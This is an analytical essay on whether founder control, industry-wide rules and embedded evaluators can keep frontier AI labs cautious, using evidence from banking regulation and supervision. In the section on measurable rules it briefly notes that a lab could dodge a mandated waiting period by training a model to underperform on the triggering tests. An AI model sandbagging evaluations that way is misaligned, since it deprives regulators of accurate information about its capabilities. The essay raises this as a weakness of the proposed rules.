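The other large American labs answer to a founder or a parent company. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have about half at Alphabet. Google DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking more legal independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls. xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, a commitment that a founder with enough votes can remove, and it had given up that status by May 2024.

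### What votes cannot protect

Julian Robertson owned Tiger Management and nobody could dismiss him, but he closed it after his clients left. Founders who control a lab can likewise lose the outside money it depends on. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, put Anthropic's future leases for compute and infrastructure at $417 billion. If caution cut its sales, the founders could stay in office and still be unable to pay for those leases. Lenders could refuse to lend, and new investors could offer a much lower price for shares.

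OpenAI's directors had full legal power to remove Altman in 2023, but they could not stop the staff from threatening to join Microsoft. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, used that episode to ask who at Anthropic could refuse in practice when safety and profit conflict. Anthropic's founders are in a stronger position than those directors were because they also run the company and have many loyal staff, advantages the trustees lack.

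Investors can also influence a protected founder through the share price. Meta's shares lost about two-thirds of their value in 2022, partly because investors disliked its spending on virtual reality. Zuckerberg, who could ignore their votes, continued the project but cut 11,000 jobs and reduced planned spending.

Zuckerberg's persistence also shows that founders with control can continue an expensive expansion over investors' objections, just as they could pause. Founder control therefore makes an industry more careful only if founders are more careful than the investors they overrule. If Musk or Zuckerberg chose to release a dangerous model, outside shareholders who feared the consequences could not vote them out.

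Investors don't seem to demand much compensation for giving up their votes. They paid more than the expected price for Anthropic's shares. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies with more than one class of share beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class lagged by 2.4. But founders of promising companies can insist on keeping control, so the companies' prospects may explain the difference. Their success is also weak evidence of whether investors would tolerate a founder who used that control to slow down.

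### Whether anyone has blocked a profitable decision

Anthropic's trust has not publicly blocked or delayed anything. Managers announced the restricted release of Mythos and the November training delay as their own decisions. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, the trust had not yet appointed a majority of the board. Trustees may have changed decisions in private, but outsiders cannot check.

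The clearest case at a frontier lab is OpenAI, which is controlled by a charity. In December 2024 the company proposed a restructuring that would have ended that control. Investors wanted the change, and SoftBank could have halved a planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI did not restructure in time. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed that the charity would keep control. Charitable ownership mattered because it gave the attorneys general a legal reason to intervene, but OpenAI's own board had supported the original plan. Investors also got much of what they wanted, since the final restructuring removed the limits on their profits.

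Outside AI, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's has had an independent board to protect its social mission since Unilever bought it in 2000. In 2021 the company announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever in response. The legal scholar Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that the board's members could do as they liked, whatever the damage to Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed". But Unilever bypassed the board in 2022 by selling Ben & Jerry's Israeli business to a local company, which kept the ice cream on sale.

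## Rules and supervisors that hold all competitors back together

Shareholders can't dismiss a founder who controls the votes, but the founder's company still has competitors, some of which may be less careful. A rule that binds every firm addresses that problem directly. Funders and customers can't escape the burden of caution by moving to a rival, because the rival must follow the same rule.

In the earlier example of two labs, the careful one scored 0.8 for caution and the fast one 0.2, and selection lowered the average by 0.075. If a law now sets a minimum of 0.6, and growth falls linearly as caution rises, the fast lab's growth factor drops from 2.5 to about 1.83. Average caution immediately rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and selection then lowers it by only 0.01. Selection has less effect because the law cuts the gaps in both caution and growth to a third of their former size. A minimum of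 0.8 would eliminate the selection effect, but a lab that was more careful than the law required would still grow more slowly than the rest.

This assumes that the law covers every competitor and that somebody enforces it. Bank regulation has often left out some competitors and been poorly enforced, and economists have learned a good deal from these failures.

### When some lenders no longer had to obey

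In 1999, American states began passing laws against predatory lending, such as making loans without considering whether the borrower could repay. By 2007 twenty states and the District of Columbia had one. In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, exempted those banks from the state laws. Mortgage brokers, independent lenders and state-chartered banks still had to comply.

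Di Maggio and Kermani (2016), in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, studied the 2004 exemption of national banks from state laws against predatory lending. They compared counties where national banks had made a large share of loans before 2004 with counties where they had made a small share, in states with and without such laws, before and after the exemption. A change that affected national banks everywhere, or a whole state, would therefore not distort the result. In states with such laws, annual lending rose 11% to 15% more in the counties where national banks were strongest than in those where they were weakest. Lending in the two groups of counties had followed similar trends before the exemption.

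House prices in the first group also rose faster and later fell more sharply. Late payments there were about 30% lower during the boom, apparently because struggling households could borrow more, so in 2006 the exemption would have seemed to make lending safer. In the recession, late payments were higher by a similar amount.

The lenders that still had to comply with the law saw that their competitors' exemption threatened their business. Even New Century, a large subprime lender that was itself incautious and went bankrupt in 2007, warned in its annual report for 2004 that exempt competitors might "capture market share from us".

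Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2016), in *Partial Deregulation and Competition*, found that national banks made more loans with prepayment penalties (charges for paying off a mortgage early). Where national banks had a larger share of the market, other lenders responded by offering risky features that the state laws did not restrict, such as interest-only payments. This is better evidence that careless competitors change other firms' behaviour than the link between new lenders and lower denial rates, because the change began with a decision in Washington rather than with anything in the local market. It also means that an incomplete rule can make even the firms it covers less cautious.

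### Saving in good years

From 2000, Spain required all its banks to set aside part of their profits in good years, before any particular loan had gone bad, and let them draw on the money when losses came. The amount depended on each bank's mix of loans, so the rule cost some banks much more than others.

*Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2012) uses a register of business loans from 1999 to 2010 to study how these buffers affect lending. It compares loans to the same company from different banks, so a change in how much the company wants to borrow can't explain why one bank cuts its lending and another doesn't.

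Banks that had to build larger buffers lent less at first, but within three quarters their customers were borrowing as much as before because other lenders had filled the gap. The rule did more good in the recession, when companies could not switch lenders as easily. A bank that entered the crisis with a buffer one percentage point larger provided about nine percentage points more credit.

The buffers did not stop Spain's property boom, and in 2012 the country borrowed about €41 billion from other euro members to rescue its banks. Such rules seem better at limiting the damage from a crash than at slowing the risk-taking that leads to it. This seriously limits their usefulness for AI, because much of the case for slowing down is that some accidents would be too large to absorb.

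### What supervisors add

Supervisors check whether banks obey the rules and press them to manage their risks better. It is hard to measure how much this helps because supervisors spend the most time on risky banks, so simply comparing closely supervised banks with others would make supervision look harmful.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, got around this by using differences between Federal Reserve districts. The Fed supervises banks' parent companies through twelve districts, whose boundaries date from 1913. In 2014 the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion of assets, and the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion, so a bank with $20 billion would be a priority in St Louis but not in New York. According to supervisors' time records, the five or so largest banks in each district received more than twice the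 hours that their size, complexity and condition would predict.

Hirtle and colleagues matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. The closely supervised banks' share of bad loans was roughly 15% to 25% lower, and their earnings varied less, especially in downturns. Yet they were just as profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

This counts against the idea that caution slows a firm down, which is the first step in the claim that competition selects against caution. Supervisors may support a bank's risk managers against colleagues who want quick profits, or pass on good methods they have seen elsewhere. However, a leading bank in a small district may also have loyal customers and weak competitors, and Hirtle and colleagues could not rule out that these advantages made it safer.

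In 1983, the regional body that supervised thrifts in Texas and four other states moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. Nearly all its supervisory staff resigned, and only two supervisors made the move. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) found that, with so few supervisors left, thrifts in the region raised risky property investments by as much as five percentage points of their assets, compared with thrifts elsewhere under identical rules. The region's thrifts stopped adding risk two years later, when examiners arrived from other parts of the country.

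More of these thrifts failed, and their failures cost the deposit insurer more. Similar commercial banks in the same states, which had a different supervisor, showed no such pattern, so the region's oil slump is an unlikely explanation. The final version of the study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), adds that the neglected thrifts grew faster.

This is consistent with the finding that close supervision doesn't slow growth, because the two cases are different. Extra supervision may improve a reasonably well-run bank with little downside, while a thrift that hardly anyone is watching can grow very quickly by making bad loans. Competition for growth probably does the most damage when supervision is that weak.

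### How lending escaped the rules

Between 1998 and 2007 Britain's regulator set a separate capital requirement for each bank, ranging from 8% to 23% of its risk-weighted assets. The regulator looked mainly at a bank's organisation and reporting systems, so changes in the requirement were unlikely to reflect demand for the bank's loans. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) found that banks cut their lending when their requirements rose.

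The local branches of foreign banks did not have to meet these requirements, because regulators in their home countries supervised them. They made up 173 of the 277 banks in the sample. When requirements rose for their competitors, the branches lent more, which offset about a third of the fall in those competitors' lending.

Banking groups that owned both kinds of business could have moved loans from one to the other. In related work, Aiyar and colleagues found that competition between separate banks also caused much of the leakage. They concluded that regulators in different countries would have to cooperate.

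American regulators had a similar experience with leveraged loans, which go to companies that already have heavy debts. In 2013 they issued guidance telling banks to be more careful with these loans. *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after supervisors had clarified it. Much of the business moved to nonbank lenders, whose volume nearly doubled, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Bank Report Examines the Effects of US Leveraged Lending Guidance*.

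These lenders were no more lax than the banks, so the loans may not have become worse. But the lenders borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new loans, which would have brought some of the risk back to the banks.

Leakage could matter much more with frontier AI than with lending, where a cut still does some good even if a third of it leaks away. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's warning that "the defection of one company" would put the public at risk even if most others operated safely.

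### Lenient regulators and fading memories

Some firms follow the rules but choose who enforces them. Many American banks with state charters alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this rotation to compare the two. Federal examiners lowered a bank's safety rating about twice as often as state examiners did, even though both applied the same rules to the same banks.

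Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, switched its supervisor from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision in March 2007. That agency depended on fees from the firms it supervised, and Congress abolished it after the crisis. Shopping for a supervisor in this way may not be typical. Di Maggio and Kermani cite research showing that the banks that changed supervisors between 1970 and 2003 were mostly small, and that in later years the usual reason was a merger.

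Governments also relax rules as time passes after a crisis. Until 2018, US banks automatically faced stricter supervision once they had $50 billion in assets. Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion that year. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it collapsed in March 2023. In its review of the collapse, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also the lighter rules and supervisors who had been slow to act.

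The loosening resumed in 2025. That November, regulators lowered the largest banks' leverage ratio, a capital requirement that ignores how risky a bank's assets are. The change, which took full effect in April 2026, reduced the capital that their banking subsidiaries must hold by more than $200 billion, though the requirement for the parent companies fell by less than 2%. The regulators argued, reasonably, that the old ratio discouraged banks from holding safe government bonds. The Federal Reserve's board also planned to shrink its supervision and regulation division by about 30% by the end of 2026.

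In December 2025 the OCC and the FDIC withdrew their guidance on leveraged loans, partly because it had driven lending to firms outside their supervision. Extending the guidance to those firms would have required powers the regulators did not have, and dropping it was easier.

### Why the labs can't simply agree

Labs that want to slow down together could try to agree to it by contract, without waiting for a law. Amodei has conceded that this is legally difficult, and the main obstacle is competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without asking whether it did any good, and customers can sue for three times their losses. A court could see a promise among labs to train smaller models or release them later as such a deal. It might treat a shared safety standard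 more leniently, but labs can't count on that.

Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society that had forbidden engineers to compete on price, arguing that price competition would produce cheap and dangerous designs. The Court replied that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial, and that anyone who wants an exception should ask Congress. Labs that defended a joint restraint on safety grounds would be making almost the same argument as the society.

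Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious of coordination on safety, because rivals who are free to coordinate may agree to do less. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the arrangement. The three carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

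Labs can legally slow down on their own and lobby together for a law. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements that serve national defence, which gives the companies some protection from antitrust lawsuits. A law that imposed the same limit on every lab would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute have not made an agreement with one another.

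### Examiners inside the labs

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside examiners with employee-like access to a lab's models and training. They would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit them, and Amodei wrote at the end of November that it had begun working with them. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his wider proposal, a much smaller step than admitting evaluators.

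His comparison with the supervisors who work inside banks describes the evaluators' access better than their powers. A bank supervisor who finds a problem can start with a private warning and go on to a public order, a fine, or limits on the bank's growth and dividends. An evaluator invited by a lab can report a problem but can't order the lab to fix it.

American thrift examiners had a similarly limited role in the early 1980s. They checked the books for rule violations but could not order a thrift to write down a bad loan. Separate supervisors had to act on their reports, and the Dallas region had hardly any left. Evaluators could still be useful without enforcement powers, because labs that have tied their safety rules to their rivals' conduct need someone to confirm what those rivals are doing.

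Amodei also writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. A recommendation doesn't remove the penalty on caution, because a lab that ignores the recommendation saves the time and money it would have spent on evaluators and protects any secrets it feared they might see.

### Speed limits and three bills

In June 2026 Amodei called for the government to require testing for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, which went further than President Trump's executive order on AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay turned this into five principles for legislation, which Stanton describes. Labs would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies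 or licensed examiners would test the models, and the government could block their release or internal use. Every frontier lab would have to accept embedded evaluators.

The remaining two principles would limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without human involvement, and how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would help enforce the first limit. Both limits would bind Anthropic's rivals too, unlike the 14-day wait and the training delay that Anthropic has imposed on itself.

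Members of Congress had proposed three major AI bills by early December. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require labs to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside labs, let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for some of what their models do.

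The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's principles. But even if it became law in January 2027, its 18-month delay means most of its measures would not take effect until mid-2028, well after the date by which Amodei fears a swarm of AI agents could do enormous damage.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Amodei also wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz). The OCC's exemption of 2004 gave national banks an advantage by freeing them from stricter state rules. A federal AI law that overrode stronger state laws for every lab would give no lab that advantage, but it would lower the minimum for all of them.

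The bills' prospects are uncertain. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but the political scientist Steven Cohen told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy, thought some Republicans might cooperate after seeing the consequences of doing nothing.

### Where AI development could escape

Each kind of rule would leave a different part of AI development outside it, and would give examiners different things to measure:

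| Rule | What could escape | What examiners could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Labs in countries that don't require them | Access given, incidents reported |
| Approval before release | Models that a lab uses only internally | Results of safety tests |
| Waiting period before a model helps to build others | Foreign labs, and research with older models | Days waited, records of what the model worked on |
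| Limit on the growth of capabilities | Foreign labs, and open-weight models already published | Training compute, scores on standard tests |

Internal use may be the most serious gap. A lab that must wait for permission to sell a model could still use it to write code and run experiments for the next one. Approval rules that applied only to releases might even encourage this, since the lab would have spare computing power while it waited. Competition would then favour the labs that gained the most from models no outsider had approved. Amodei's principles cover internal use for this reason.

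Foreign labs resemble the foreign bank branches in Britain because domestic limits would not apply to them. Amodei proposes to counter Chinese competition by blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stopping Chinese companies from renting data centres abroad, and guarding American labs' secrets. These measures could make the Chinese AI industry smaller and slower, but they would not make it more careful. A limit on American labs would also have to be loose enough for them to stay ahead, unless China accepted a similar limit.

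Anybody can download and run an open-weight model. A government can forbid a company to publish one, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. If rules delayed the leading labs' products or made them more expensive, some customers would switch to these copies and remove the safeguards.

The leveraged loan market suggests one way to close such gaps. Lenders that the guidance didn't cover borrowed from banks that it did, so regulators could have reached those lenders through the banks. Similarly, many AI developers that fell outside a law on labs would still rent chips from large cloud companies. A government could require the cloud companies to report big training runs or to refuse customers that had not complied with its rules.

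### What a regulator could count

A capital requirement is easy to check because it sets a minimum ratio of the owners' money in a bank to the bank's assets, with each asset weighted for risk. Banks still found ways around it by holding assets whose weights understated their risk. Before 2008, American rules gave highly rated mortgage securities a weight of 20%. A bank with $43 billion of them, as much as Citigroup had kept, could meet an 8% requirement with about $690 million of capital, instead of $3.4 billion at full weight.

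Training compute is the closest equivalent for AI. A California law passed in 2025 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. But labs keep getting more ability from the same compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, then two years later a model trained just under the threshold would be as capable as one that originally needed about nine times the threshold.

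Amodei's waiting period has a similar weakness. Its length, 60 or 90 days, is easy to check, but someone must first judge whether a new model is "significantly" more capable than earlier ones. A lab could try to avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements or by training a model to do badly on the tests that trigger the wait.

Supervision can still help without a good ratio. Since the 1990s bank supervisors have increasingly judged how well a bank manages its risks, which no formula can settle, and the closely supervised banks in Hirtle and colleagues' study were still safer. But examiners judge differently, as the gap between federal and state examiners shows. Labs that suspected their rivals had more lenient examiners would again have a reason to cut corners.

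### Who would gain from the rules

Large companies sometimes welcome rules that their smaller competitors can't afford. Suppose that complying with a safety law costs any lab $200 million a year. A lab with revenue of $80 billion would spend 0.25% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $400 million would spend 50%. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of seeking regulation to put smaller competitors at a disadvantage.

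A law can spare small companies by applying only above a certain size, but this gives companies another way to escape the rules. Silicon Valley Bank grew large enough to cause a panic while staying below the threshold Congress had set. The conflict between sparing small companies and preventing such escapes may be less severe in AI, because a company that can pay billions to train a frontier model can also pay for evaluators. A threshold based on what a model can do, or on what it cost to train, would exempt most start-ups but still cover a small company that built a dangerous model.

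The design of a limit on how fast AI models may improve would matter more to competitors than the cost of paperwork. Suppose the leading lab's models score 100 on some scale of ability and a challenger's score 60. If each may improve by at most 20% a year, they can reach 120 and 72 after one year, and the gap between them will have grown from 40 points to 48. If the law instead limits only how far anyone may go beyond the current best model, the challenger can catch up as fast as it is able.

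The second version is fairer to newcomers, but it would bring more labs close to the front, where the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives labs the strongest reason to cut safety. A limit of this kind would therefore depend even more on examiners who could check that no lab was exceeding it.
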